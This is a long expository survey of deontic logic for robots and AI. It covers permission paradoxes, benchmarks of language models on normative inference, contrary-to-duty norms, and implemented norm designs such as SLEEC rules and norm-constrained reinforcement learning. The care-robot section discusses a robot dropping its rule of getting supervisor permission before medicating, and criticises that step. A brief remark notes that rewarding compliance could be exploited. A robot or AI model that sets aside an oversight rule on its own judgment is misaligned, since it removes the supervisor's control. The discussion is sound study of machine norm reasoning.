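Some philosophers and linguists respond that SDL gives the correct meaning of the host's sentence, and that guests infer from the host's choice of words that each drink is allowed. A cooperative host who wanted to allow only coffee would have mentioned only coffee. Inferences of this kind are called implicatures. Negation is good evidence for this view. If "you may take tea or coffee" meant that each is allowed, then denying it would mean only that at least one of them isn't. But "you may not take tea or coffee" rules out both, as SDL predicts. However, this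 view makes permission rules hard to use without a theory of conversation. A robot that reads "you may use the lift or the stairs" and draws only logical consequences can't conclude that it may use the lift.

Others introduce a different operator, on which p is permitted only if every way of bringing p about is acceptable. Free choice then holds, since every way of taking tea is also a way of taking tea or coffee. Step 1 fails, because every way of repeating the instructions may be acceptable while some ways of making "repeat the instructions or leak the answer" true are not. But this operator permits too much in other cases. Repeating the instructions is logically equivalent to either repeating them and giving Jesse the answer or repeating them and not giving it. By free choice, a tutor that may repeat the instructions may therefore repeat them and give Jesse the answer. To prevent this,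 one must either stop treating logically equivalent sentences alike or limit the operator to normal ways of doing something, and then explain what is normal.

A third group restricts the rules. One can drop step 1, but this is the equivalent, for permission, of giving up RM. It has the same drawback, because a permission to do two things would no longer imply a permission to do each.

*Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) restricts step 2 instead. It uses separate operators for weak and strong permission, and allows inferring strong permission for p from strong permission for "p or q" only if p is weakly permitted. If someone carelessly writes that the tutor may repeat the instructions or give Jesse the answer, the ban on giving answers blocks the inference that the tutor may give the answer, but the tutor may still repeat the instructions.

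This version looks the most useful for a robot, but the guard is not enough by itself. If step 1 still held for strong permission, the robot could use the express permission to repeat the instructions to derive an express permission to repeat them or open the window. Since nothing forbids opening the window, it could then derive an express permission to open it. Every gap in the norm base would become an express permission, which is the closure rule in its strongest form. Step 1 therefore has to be dropped for strong permission as well.

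An engineer who writes the norm base by hand can avoid most of this by entering "may take tea" and "may take coffee" separately. The problem comes back when a program has to read rules that people wrote in ordinary English.

### How language models handle "may" and "or"

In October 2025, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues at Keio University in Tokyo published a test of such reading in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave models a premise and a conclusion and asked whether the conclusion follows. The main task covers 11 patterns, such as "obligatory, so permitted", "not permitted, so not obligatory" and "permitted, so obligatory". Three of the patterns involve "or", and on these the answer key follows common sense rather than SDL. The step from "you may travel to Japan or France" to "you may travel to Japan" counts as valid, while "you may sing, so you may sing or dance" and Ross's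 inference count as invalid.

The researchers wrote templates and had another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, fill them with content that fits common sense, contradicts it, or uses invented words. After corrections by hand, they had 640 problems about obligation and permission. They also built matching problems about knowledge and possibility, and a set of two-premise syllogisms.

Ozeki and colleagues tested five models, all from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models and Phi-4. With instructions alone, GPT-4o did best on the 640 problems, at 84%, and the smaller Llama model did worst, at 70%. When the prompt also contained one solved example of each pattern, GPT-4o reached 97%. The examples included the inference that one must mail or burn the letter, marked as bad, so, as the researchers note, the higher score may partly come from matching the form of the example.

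Without examples, GPT-4o gave the expected rejection of Ross's inference 40% of the time, and the larger Llama model only 10%. With examples, both reached 100%. The paper reports that the models did well on free choice and tended to accept the reverse step, from "may A" to "may A or B". Its detailed table contradicts both the text and the printed examples of errors. The scores for these two patterns appear to be swapped, so their exact percentages are doubtful.

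Without examples, GPT-4o accepted the step from "obligatory" to "permitted" (axiom D) in only 57% of cases, though it accepted the logically equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory" every time. Ozeki and colleagues attribute much of this to wording. In one problem, the premise is "You must take care of your health" and the conclusion is "You can choose to take care of your health". GPT-4o rejected the conclusion because "can choose to" suggests that the matter is optional. Many people would do the same, so the rejection is probably due more to that phrase than to a failure of logic. Still, the example shows how easily a rule about what is not forbidden can be read as one about what is optional.

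Applying a whole body of rules is harder than solving these one-step problems. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks that require applying American legal rules to cases. The best model tested in April 2026 got 44.4% of the hardest numerical tasks right.

The Keio group studied "or" again in October 2026. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) compared three ordinary models with four reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Each pattern had 20 problems. The figures show how often the models gave the answer the researchers took to be the everyday one.

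| Inference | Everyday answer | Reasoning models | Ordinary models, told to reason step by step | Ordinary models, answering directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May A or B, so may A | Yes | 36.3% | 80.0% | 95.0% |
| Must A, so must A or B | No | 12.5% | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| May A, so may also not A | Yes | 16.3% | 38.3% | 53.3% |

So the reasoning models mostly followed SDL, and instructions only partly changed this. Across all the patterns where logic and everyday judgment diverge, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models gave the everyday answer 18% of the time by default, 51% when told to consider what people would naturally infer, and never when told to use strict formal logic. Ozeki and colleagues took the everyday answers from the literature on logic and language, and they leave checking them against people's judgments of these particular sentences to future work. "Undetermined" also counted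 as a miss, and one of the ordinary models often gave that answer.

The two groups of models differ in more than how long they reason. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) isolates that factor by changing only how much each model reasons before answering. It studies a different inference, from "A or B" to "not both". More reasoning made 30 of 40 open models read "or" or "some" more literally, and for Qwen3-32B the share of "not both" readings fell by 46.5 percentage points. A few models moved the other way. When the researchers interrupted the reasoning at different points and asked for an answer, models often gave the everyday reading early on and the literal one at the end.

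Nobody seems to have run this experiment on free choice permission. If the result carries over, a robot told "you may use the lift or the stairs" could reach different conclusions about the lift depending on how long its language model reasons. Storing the two permissions as separate entries, and having a person check them, would remove that source of error.

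## Norms with conditions, exceptions and conflicts

Most of the norms a robot needs are conditional. Jesse's tutor must withhold the answers if an exam is under way, but not the next day. SDL can express such a norm in two ways, with the arrow outside O or inside it. If e means "an exam is under way" and a means "the tutor gives Jesse the answer", the exam rule is either e → O¬a or O(e → ¬a), but neither matches what people mean by the rule.

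In propositional logic, a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. On a Sunday with no exam, e → O¬a is therefore true, but so is e → O a. For this reason, Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, reject this way of translating conditional obligations. The translation also leaves no room for exceptions. If e → O¬a is true, it stays true when we add any further fact to the condition, such as a fire in the building that only the answer could put out.

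Putting the arrow inside O causes different problems. O(e → ¬a) means that every ideal world lacks either the exam or the leak. The ideal worlds might contain no exam, so the tutor can't conclude O¬a just because an exam is under way. Prohibitions also generate absurd conditionals. If leaking the answer is forbidden, then O(a → b) is true for any b, including "the tutor sets fire to the school".

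### Chisholm's four sentences

Roderick Chisholm's 1963 puzzle shows that choosing carefully between the two translations doesn't help. It consists of four sentences:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

Sentence 3 is a contrary-to-duty norm, which van der Torre and Tan define as an obligation that is in force only if someone has violated another one. The tutor's duty to report a leak is also a contrary-to-duty norm.

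The four sentences seem consistent, since people like Jones are common. They also seem independent, in that none of them follows from the other three. A good translation should preserve both features. Let h be "Jones goes to help" and t be "Jones tells them he is coming". If we follow the wording closely, SDL gives a contradiction:

1. O h
2. O(h → t)
3. ¬h → O¬t
4. ¬h
5. O t. From lines 1 and 2, by axiom K.
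6. O¬t. From lines 3 and 4.
7. ¬O¬t. From line 5, by axiom D.

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, which uses a version of the paradox about apologising, concludes that the mistake must be in the translation, in SDL, or in our intuition that the sentences are consistent.

Changing the translation removes the contradiction but makes at least one sentence redundant.

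| "If he goes, he tells them" | "If he does not go, he does not tell them" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(h → t) | ¬h → O¬t | Contradiction |
| h → O t | ¬h → O¬t | h → O t follows from ¬h |
| O(h → t) | O(¬h → ¬t) | O(¬h → ¬t) follows from O h |
| h → O t | O(¬h → ¬t) | Both conditionals are redundant |

Since Jones does not go, h → O t is true whatever t stands for, so "if he goes, he ought to insult them" would also be true. O(¬h → ¬t) is redundant because Jones goes in every ideal world, so the conditional is true there whatever comes after the arrow.

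Line 6 uses **factual detachment**, which derives an obligation from a conditional norm and the fact that its condition holds. Line 5 uses **deontic detachment**, which derives an obligation from a conditional norm and the claim that its condition ought to hold. The tutor needs factual detachment to apply the exam rules once an exam has started. It needs deontic detachment to plan ahead. For example, if the school must hold an exam on Friday, and holding one requires printed papers, someone ought to print them. But a logic that allows both kinds of detachment without restriction implies that Jones both ought and ought not to tell his neighbours.

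James Forrester's 1984 puzzle of the gentle murder needs only factual detachment. Smith ought not to murder Jones, but if he does, he ought to murder him gently. Smith does murder Jones, so he ought to murder him gently. Nobody can murder someone gently without murdering them, so by the rule RM, Smith ought to murder Jones. Some philosophers reply that only the gentleness is obligatory. That is surely what the speaker means, but O applies to the whole sentence "Smith murders Jones gently" and cannot apply to the manner alone.

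### Ranking the worlds

One repair replaces the arrow with a two-place operator. O(B | A) reads "B is obligatory given A", and logicians call it dyadic because it takes two sentences. Its models rank worlds from better to worse, instead of just separating the ideal ones from the rest. O(B | A) is true if B holds in all the best worlds where A holds. A suitable ranking for Jones is:

| Rank | Jones goes | Jones tells them |
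|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no |
| 3 | no | no |
| 4 (worst) | no | yes |

Jones goes in the best world overall, so he ought to go. He tells his neighbours in the best world where he goes, and doesn't tell them in the best world where he stays at home. All three norms are therefore true even if the actual world is the third or the fourth. They are also independent. For example, swapping the bottom two rows would make the contrary-to-duty norm false without affecting the others.

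This approach keeps deontic detachment and gives up factual detachment. In the best world Jones tells his neighbours, so the unconditional "Jones ought to tell them" remains true while he sits at home. Engesser and Ciabattoni consider the difficulty with factual detachment the main weakness of logics based on such rankings. One remedy is to include in the condition everything that Jones can no longer change. If the last bus has left, the condition includes his not going, and he ought not to tell them. If he can still catch it, he ought to go and tell them. This gives sensible advice, but a robot that uses it must know which facts can still be changed as well as which are true.

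Rankings handle exceptions less well. Piazza and Sabatini discuss the rule that one ought not to eat with one's fingers, unless the meal is asparagus. Suppose etiquette also requires fingers for asparagus. Both norms can be true in a ranking only if the best worlds with a meal contain no asparagus. If one of those worlds did contain asparagus, it would also be among the best asparagus worlds, and the diner would have to both use their fingers and not use them. Asparagus is therefore forbidden given a meal, as if eating it were a violation rather than an innocent exception.

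### Keeping norms apart from formulas

Input/output logic stores each norm as a pair, a condition and an obligation, instead of using the arrow. Jones's three norms are (always, go), (go, tell) and (not go, not tell), and the input is the fact that he does not go. In the simplest version of the logic, only facts can trigger a norm, so the output is "go" and "do not tell". This is consistent and fits the situation fairly well, since Jones still has a duty that he is neglecting and should not mislead his neighbours.

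Some versions also feed the output back in as input, which amounts to deontic detachment. "Go" then triggers "tell", and the clash returns. Makinson and van der Torre addressed this in 2001 by adding constraints. The logic keeps as many norms as it can while the output stays consistent with the facts. It therefore sets aside (always, go), which conflicts with the fact that Jones does not go. The output is then only "do not tell", which Jones can still obey. The norm he broke remains in the norm base, so a robot could compare it with the facts and record the violation.

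Another approach uses defeasible rules, whose conclusions hold unless something defeats them, and a priority order for settling conflicts between them. If both kinds of detachment are allowed, Jones's duty to go supports telling the neighbours, and the fact that he isn't going supports not telling them. A designer could rank rules triggered by facts above rules triggered by duties, in which case Jones ought not to tell them. Without a priority order, a cautious reasoner would draw neither conclusion, while a credulous one would accept either but not both together.

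The priority order must not also defeat the duty to go. Jones violates that duty by staying at home, and a system that let this defeat the duty would excuse him. Piazza and Sabatini discuss a case from van der Torre and Tan that separates exceptions from violations. It has three norms: there ought not to be a fence around your house; if there is a fence, it ought to be white; and if you have a dog, there ought to be a white fence. An owner with a dog and a white fence falls under the exception and has done nothing wrong. An owner with a white fence and no dog has violated the first norm, but has followed the second by making the fence white.

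A system that always prefers the norm with the more specific condition would get this wrong. "If there is a fence" is more specific than no condition, so building a fence would cancel the ban on fences. Piazza and Sabatini avoid this by listing the dog but not the fence among the facts that block the ban. Someone has to decide which facts belong on that list, because the form of the norms doesn't determine them.

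### The care robot's dilemma

Chisholm's conflict disappears once a logic treats the conditions correctly, but other conflicts are real. In the conference volume *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues (2023) complain that research on machine ethics seems to have overlooked both the paradoxes of deontic logic and conflicts between norms. Scheutz and Malle's earlier paper, *Think and Do the Right Thing*, is at least a partial exception. It describes a robot that looks after a largely immobile patient at home. The patient is in excruciating pain and asks for medication. The robot must keep the patient's pain as low as possible, but it must also get a remote supervisor's permission before giving any medication. It knows that the medication would be harmless, but it tries repeatedly to reach the supervisor and fails.

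With m for "the robot gives the medication", s for "the supervisor has given permission" and p for "the patient is in pain", their derivation begins:

1. ¬s → O¬m
2. p → O m
3. ¬s
4. p
5. O¬m. From lines 1 and 3.
6. O m. From lines 2 and 4.

Their seventh line adds that the robot cannot both give the medication and not give it. Scheutz and Malle point out that this is not yet a logical contradiction, but becomes one if we add the principle that obligations are consistent, which is SDL's axiom D. A robot reasoning in SDL would conclude that one of its premises is false, though all of them describe its situation correctly.

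Dropping axiom D isn't enough, because any conflict between O m and O¬m would still oblige the robot to do everything. Let b be any act, such as throwing the patient's phone out of the window. By RM, O m implies O(m ∨ b). Combining this with O¬m gives an obligation to make "m or b" true without doing m, which implies O b. Van der Torre and Tan block this argument by dividing the reasoning into two phases, the first for combining obligations and the second for weakening them. The step from O m to O(m ∨ b) is a weakening, so its result can no longer be combined with O¬m. The logic must also prohibit combining O m and O¬m directly, since that would give an impossible obligation, which implies every other one.

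Scheutz and Malle also consider the principle that "ought" implies "can". If the robot ought to do each of two things, and therefore ought to do both, the principle implies that it can do both, but in a dilemma it can't. They suggest that the robot could escape the dilemma by reasoning that it has no obligation to obtain permission, because it can't, and that it can then also drop the rule against giving medication without permission. The last step is doubtful because the robot can refrain from giving the medication even when it can't reach the supervisor, so the principle gives it no reason to drop the rule. A permission rule that lapsed whenever the supervisor was unavailable would offer little protection against a robot that misjudged a drug.

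A priority order resolves the conflict more directly. The robot concludes only O m if relieving pain ranks above the permission rule, and only O¬m if the ranking is reversed. Both results are consistent, but whoever sets the order makes the moral decision in advance, and a fixed order will sometimes be wrong. Relief should probably come first when the medication is known to be harmless, and permission should come first when the medication might interact with the patient's other drugs. The order therefore needs its own conditions. Scheutz and Malle say that human obligations differ in priority and strength, but they don't formalise an order among them.

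The robot software they describe has a list of impermissible actions. If an action is on the list, the software first looks for a permissible alternative. If there is none and the robot has a moral reasoner, the software uses it to assess whether not acting would be worse. The robot may then perform the action, but the action stays on the list. The software therefore treats giving the medication as a justified violation that the robot should be ready to explain to the supervisor, rather than as an exception that needs no explanation.

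Orders from people can create similar conflicts. Suppose the robot ought to follow the patient's orders and ought not to harm anyone, and the patient gives an order that it cannot carry out without causing harm. Scheutz and Malle use a principle close to RM to derive that the robot ought to cause harm, which conflicts with its duty not to. A logic without that principle would avoid this conclusion, but the robot still could not satisfy both norms.

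### Default assumptions about facts

The logic that Piazza and Sabatini published in December 2025 has no O operator inside its formulas. It treats norms as rules of inference and marks each conclusion as a fact, an obligation or a permission. Each line of a derivation carries two lists, one of conditions that must hold and one of statements that must not follow. A derivation counts as a proof only if every line respects both lists.

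The main addition is that facts can be defeasible too. In one example, Mary is an adult, so by default she is employed, and if she is employed she ought to fill in an income tax form. Once we learn that she is a university student, we can no longer conclude that she is employed or that she ought to fill in the form. A robot could use this to act on what is normally the case. The tutor might assume that anyone sitting at a desk during an exam is taking it, and stop applying the norms that depend on this assumption to someone it learns is only repairing the desk.

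Piazza and Sabatini's version of Chisholm's puzzle is about a manager who ought to review a budget. If she reviews it, she ought to submit it for approval, and if she doesn't, she ought not to submit it. Only the fact of a review can trigger the norm to submit the budget, so deontic detachment never applies. They also require these obligations to be consistent with the facts. If we assume no facts, the manager ought to review the budget. If we assume that she hasn't reviewed it, she ought not to submit it. No proof combines the two into a single obligation to review the budget and not submit it.

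The consistency check has a drawback, because a duty drops out once we assume that the manager has broken it. In Piazza and Sabatini's parking example, someone who double-parks, and who ought not to, ought to pay a fine. The fine depends on the duty not to double-park still being in force after the violation, so they leave the check out of the parking rule. A designer who used their logic would have to decide, for each norm, whether the duty should survive a violation.

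Piazza and Sabatini's logic is credulous in a dilemma. They prove that it derives an obligation exactly when the obligation belongs to at least one maximal set of norms that can apply together. In Plato, Euthyphro is prosecuting his own father for murder. He ought to prosecute him and ought not to dishonour him, and the logic proves each obligation separately but never both together. Similarly, it would prove that the care robot ought to give the medication and, in a different proof, that it ought not to, so the robot would still need some way to choose. Piazza and Sabatini leave priorities between norms to future work and expect them to be difficult. At present, adding a norm never removes an obligation that was already derivable, but this no longer holds once norms have priorities.

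### Norms that depend on beliefs

Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic, published in October 2026, has a two-place operator for conditional obligations and another for conditional prohibitions, but it doesn't rank worlds. The designer lists the conditional norms, and each obligation or prohibition holds when its condition is true. Listing a norm for one condition does not commit the designer to it for a narrower one. Obligations cannot apply to sentences built with "and" or "or", which blocks Ross's inference about burning the letter. An act can be both obligatory and forbidden without causing a contradiction or making everything else obligatory.

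Each norm has a weight, and the agent picks the decision with the lowest total weight of violated norms. Suppose Jones's duty to go has weight 3 and the two norms about telling his neighbours have weight 1 each. The total is 0 if he goes and tells them he is coming, 1 if he goes without telling them, 3 if he stays at home and doesn't tell them, and 4 if he stays at home after telling them. This is the same order as in the earlier ranking of worlds. Whatever the weights, if Jones stays at home, not telling his neighbours has a lower total than telling them, because it violates one norm fewer.

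Weights would also settle the care robot's dilemma in favour of the heavier norm. But unlike a strict priority order, they allow many small violations to outweigh a large one. If relieving severe pain has weight 5, six minor rules of weight 1 each could together override it. To prevent this, a designer must give each important norm a weight greater than the combined weight of all the norms below it.

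Engesser and Ciabattoni suggest handling exceptions by giving more specific norms higher weights. The asparagus problem then returns. Eating asparagus with one's fingers would carry the lowest penalty of the available choices, but still some penalty, because it counts as violating the general rule against using fingers. A robot that planned the menu would therefore have a reason to avoid asparagus. Writing the exception into the condition of the general rule would prevent this.

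The logic's distinctive feature is that a norm can depend on what an agent believes. Engesser and Ciabattoni give the example of a self-driving car with an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. The car ought to move right to let the vehicle pass (weight 1), but it must not move right if a cyclist is there (weight 2). The car can't tell whether there is a cyclist.

| Decision | Cost with a cyclist | Cost without a cyclist | Worst case |
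|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Do not move right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent assumes the worst case that its beliefs allow, so the car does not move right. If there is no cyclist, this is the wrong choice under the norms as written. Engesser and Ciabattoni therefore reformulate the norms in terms of the car's beliefs. The car ought to move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and has ruled out a cyclist, and it must not move right if it cannot rule one out. Staying put then violates neither norm. They prove that when all the norms depend on the agent's beliefs in this way, and those beliefs are correct, the best decision given its beliefs is also the best decision given the facts. Standard optimisation software could then find this decision, though they have not yet implemented or tested the method.

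The guarantee doesn't cover false beliefs, so a car that wrongly rules out a cyclist may still hit one. But the logic lets designers say how sure a robot must be before a norm applies. Suppose a stranger comes into the exam room, says she is marking the papers, and asks Jesse's tutor for the answer to question 7. If the rule is "do not give the answer to anyone you believe to be a student", the tutor may tell her, since it has no belief either way. If the rule is "do not give the answer to anyone who might be a student", the tutor must first make sure she isn't one.

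## How robots have been given norms

Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented their logic, but other researchers have written programs that work out what a robot should do from a set of norms. Four designs, published between 2006 and 2026, differ in what they store, when they do the reasoning, and how much they record about who is acting and towards whom. Most of the published tests are small examples run on a computer, with no physical robot.

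### Proving what a code leads to

In 2006, Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello proposed using formal proofs to check a robot's ethical code. Their logic, MADL, adds two operators to SDL, one meaning "this agent sees to it that" and the other "this agent ought to see to it that".

The first is a stit operator, short for "sees to it that", which makes precise the idea of an agent bringing something about. Logicians explain it with branching time, in which several futures are open at any moment and an agent's choice rules some of them out. The agent sees to it that p if p is true in every future that its choice leaves open. Many versions also require that p was not bound to happen anyway, which excludes events such as the sun rising.

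By this test, a tutor that keeps quiet about question 7 does not see to it that Jesse lacks the answer, because another student whispers it to Jesse in some of the futures that are still possible.

The best-known account of the second operator comes from John Horty's 2001 book *Agency and Deontic Logic*. In it, each possible future has a value. One choice beats another if it turns out at least as well whatever the other agents do, and better in at least one case. If an agent has finitely many choices, it ought to see to it that p when all its unbeaten choices guarantee p. Unlike O in SDL, this "ought" specifies which agent bears the duty, but it doesn't specify to whom the agent owes it.

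*Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg, 2014) reworks the 2006 example of two robots in a hospital. The first robot can end a patient's life support, and the second can delay the delivery of pain medication. The designers grade the four possible outcomes from +!! (best) to −!! (worst).

| | Second robot delays medication | Second robot does not delay |
|---|---|---|
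| First robot ends life support | −!! | −! |
| First robot does not | − | +!! |

The hospital has four candidate codes, called J, J*, O and O*. (The code O is unrelated to the operator O.) J* includes everything in J, and O* includes everything in O.

| Code | First robot | Second robot | Outcomes if both robots obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | Must end life support | No rule | −!! or −! |
| J* | Must end life support | Must delay | −!! |
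| O | No rule | Must not delay | −! or +!! |
| O* | Must not end life support | Must not delay | +!! |

Only O* guarantees the best outcome, and the proof is short:

1. Code O* is in force.
2. O* includes O, so it is obligatory that the second robot does not delay the medication.
3. O* also makes it obligatory that the first robot does not end life support.
4. In every ideal world, if neither robot does its harmful act, the outcome is +!!.
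5. The outcome is +!! in every ideal world. From lines 2, 3 and 4.

Furbach and colleagues gave the problem to a theorem prover called Hyper. It assumes that O* is in force and that some ideal world has a different outcome, then derives a contradiction. No contradiction arises under the other three codes. Code O, for example, leaves the first robot free to end life support, so some ideal worlds may contain that act.

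The proof covers only the ideal worlds, so it shows that the best outcome is obligatory under O*. Furbach and colleagues describe it as showing that this outcome "will come to pass", which is a stronger claim, because SDL allows the actual world to contain violations. The outcome happens only if the robots obey, and someone must still build them to do so.

The designers also had to write O* themselves, whereas on Horty's account they could have derived its rules from the grades. The outcome is better if the first robot leaves the life support on, whatever the second robot does, and better if the second robot delivers the medication on time, whatever the first does. Each robot therefore ought to do what O* requires, and J would be false.

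Furbach and colleagues left out the stit operator, citing a claim that MADL is not essentially different from SDL. In their version, O applies to a sentence such as "the first robot ends life support", and the robot's name is just part of that sentence. Leaving out the operator causes no problem here because each robot alone controls its own act. If both robots could switch off the same machine, the designers would need the stit operator to say whether the first robot must only refrain from switching it off or must also stop the second from doing so.

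To use an existing prover, they translated SDL into a description logic, a kind of logic for defining concepts and the links between them. Each possible world becomes an object, each sentence becomes the class of worlds where it is true, and accessibility becomes a link between objects. "It is obligatory that p" then means that every link from this world leads to a world in the class p. Seriality becomes the requirement that every world has at least one outgoing link. Description logicians call such links "roles", but they are not social roles such as teacher or nurse.

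The prover can also check whether a set of norms is consistent and whether a new norm adds anything. If J* and O were both in force, the second robot would have to delay the medication and not delay it, which axiom D excludes. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015) present the hospital case again in a shorter paper, *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*. In 2014, they planned to combine deontic logic with defeasible rules in later work, because large collections of norms often turn out to be inconsistent.

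The hospital example names its agents but gives them no roles. The code assigns the first robot its duty by name, so if the hospital replaced that robot, someone would have to rewrite the code with the new robot's name. The patients do not appear as agents.

### Norms as records

In 2020, the psychologist Malle and colleagues proposed storing each norm as a record with five fields, a format that starts from how people think about norms. The example below uses one of their norms for a robot that assists nurses, but the numbers are invented.

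| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Community | Whose norm it is | The staff and patients of a hospital |
| Context | Where it applies | A patient's room |
| Action | What it is about | Being quiet |
| Deontic operator with force | How strongly people demand or forbid the action | +0.6 |
| Prevalence | How far people actually comply | 0.9 |

Force can run from −1 for the strongest prohibitions to +1 for the strongest prescriptions, with permissions at 0. If the robot is unsure, it can store a range instead of a single number. This scale replaces the three operators with one quantity, and it changes what "permitted" means. In SDL, an obligatory action is also permitted, but on this scale a permitted action is optional. A permission also can't outweigh a prohibition, because its force is 0. A designer would have to define a separate context, with its own entry, to let Jesse's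 tutor give the answers to a colleague who is marking.

The group's experiments show how one might fill in the records. In the study where people typed norms for pictured scenes, each of the most common prohibitions also appeared in an average of 1.05 other scenes, compared with 0.125 for prescriptions.

In the follow-up study, 100 people had to recognise norms instead of producing them. They saw four scenes and 14 actions for each. Half of the actions came from the most common norms for that scene, and half came from other scenes. People accepted more than 90% of the prescriptions that belonged to the scene, and far fewer of those from other scenes. Whether a prohibition belonged to the scene mattered much less, and average acceptance stayed between 70% and 82% in both cases. People also recognised prescriptions faster in the right scene than in the wrong one, but this was not true of prohibitions.

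Malle and colleagues conclude that a robot must know the prescriptions for any setting it enters. That seems right, but the experiments can't separate the setting from the role, since each scene included both. If people say that a waitress in a restaurant is supposed to take orders, the norm may come from the restaurant or from the job. A test would need to keep the restaurant but replace the waitress with a customer, and neither study did this.

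The robot's norm base is a three-dimensional grid of contexts, actions and degrees of force. When the robot recognises a context, it loads only the norms for that context. It then looks for the way to reach its goal with the lowest penalty for violated norms. Efficiency is also a norm, perhaps with a force of 0.3. If announcing itself at a patient's door has a force of 0.7, walking straight in saves time but incurs a penalty of 0.7, while stopping to announce itself incurs at most 0.3, so the robot stops.

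The robot gets no reward for complying with a norm. If it did, it could collect endless rewards for not breaking prohibitions, such as one for every object it was not crashing into.

Human teachers would then correct the robot in a simulated game. They could tell it that it has mistaken the context, is missing a norm, or has given a norm the wrong force. As of 2020, this model had not yet been fully tested.

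A designer sets the robot's own role at the start by deciding whose norms to collect, and the grid does not record it. Other people's roles are included by dividing contexts more finely. Malle and colleagues distinguish entering a patient's room when the patient is alone, when a doctor is present and when a visitor is present. The robot can therefore behave differently in front of a doctor, but "doctor present" is only a feature of the room. If two doctors are in the room and one is the robot's supervisor, the record has no field for which doctor the norm concerns.

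### Rules with "unless"

Some designs do not use deontic operators. In 2022, Townsend and colleagues described how philosophers, lawyers and other experts can write social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) rules for a robot in plain English. The experts start from general principles and the robot's capabilities, draft a rule, look for conflicts, and revise it until none remain.

The running example is a robot in a nursing home. When the user tells it to open the curtains, it should normally open them. If the user is undressed, it should leave them closed and explain why, but if the undressed user is also highly distressed, it should open them.

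*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) translates the kinds of rules named in its title into ordinary propositional logic. The word "unless" causes most of the difficulty. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" means only that she attends if she is not in Rome. It seems to imply that she stays away if she is in Rome, but one can add, without contradiction, that she may still attend remotely from there. A clause beginning with "in which case" states what happens if she is in Rome.

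For the curtain rule, let a mean that the user asks, d that the user is dressed, and h that the user is highly distressed. The robot learns these facts from its sensors. The letters o, n and s stand for its duties to open the curtains, not to open them, and to explain why. The rule becomes three conditionals:

- a ∧ d → o
- a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s
- a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o

The robot adds the facts it has sensed and derives its duties. If the user asks while undressed and calm, the robot derives n and s. It can then pass these duties to the software that plans its movements.

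Each duty here is a single letter, so the logic does not represent what the duty requires. This avoids Ross's paradox but hides conflicts. The letters o and n have no logical connection, so a set of rules that gave the robot both duties would still count as consistent. To catch the conflict, the designer must add a rule that o and n are never both true, which amounts to stating axiom D for that one pair of duties. Troquard and colleagues mention two tools from 2023 that check rules for conflicts and redundancy while experts are still drafting them.

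They also wrote the rule as a logic program, which can use variables for people and things. The clause for a dressed user amounts to "if X asks for Y to be opened, and X is dressed, then there is a duty to open Y". The program treats anything it can't establish as false. A robot that can't tell whether the user is dressed will therefore act as if the user is undressed, which is the safer assumption, but it will also assume that the user is calm when it can't tell whether they are highly distressed.

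The clause uses X for the person asking but doesn't specify who that person is. If a fully dressed visitor asks the robot to open the curtains while the resident is changing, the program derives a duty to open them because X, the visitor, is dressed. The English rule avoids this problem because it mentions only "the user". A designer could fix the program by requiring that X live in the room, or that everybody in the room be dressed. The first fix adds a relation between a person and a place, and this kind of program can represent relations between people just as easily.

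Troquard and colleagues show this with a second example, a service desk that calls people by number. Ana has number 3, Bob has 4 and Luc has 5. Ana has agreed to give way to blind people, and Luc is blind and has asked for priority. When number 3 comes up, the program calls Luc and thanks Ana. Its rule compares two people and depends on what each has agreed to. The notation could also express that Riley supervises the robot, but the curtain rule leaves out roles because they were unnecessary there.

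### Learning under norms

The designs so far assume that the robot can work out from its rules what to do next. Reinforcement learning instead trains an agent by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a numerical reward, and it gradually learns which actions bring the most reward in the long run. Without further constraints, it will break any norm when doing so brings more reward.

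One way to impose norms is to change the agent's reward. Normative Restraining Bolts, which Emery Neufeld, Agata Ciabattoni and a colleague introduced in 2024, penalise the agent when it violates a norm. In his thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, defended in March 2026, Benoît Alcaraz argues against mixing penalties with rewards. If the agent can earn unlimited reward, a large enough reward will outweigh the penalty for any violation.

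Alcaraz follows an earlier design by Neufeld, in which the agent learns to estimate separately the reward and the number of violations it can expect from each action. It first discards every action that would lead to more violations than necessary, then takes the most rewarding action left. In his example, a self-driving taxi wants to pick up a customer in a city where the speed limit is 50 km/h. It is not allowed to stop on the road because there is a parking spot nearby.

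| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives to the parking spot at 50 km/h. In a dilemma, where every available action leads to a violation, it would still choose an action.

During training, a separate program determines what counts as a violation. It contains a model of each interested party, here the taxi company and the police, and each model includes arguments for and against applying a norm. The taxi company's model includes the argument that the ban on stopping on the road doesn't apply because the vehicle is a taxi. The same model includes a counterargument for when the taxi is off duty. The police model includes counterarguments for when there is a parking spot nearby or the road is a fast one.

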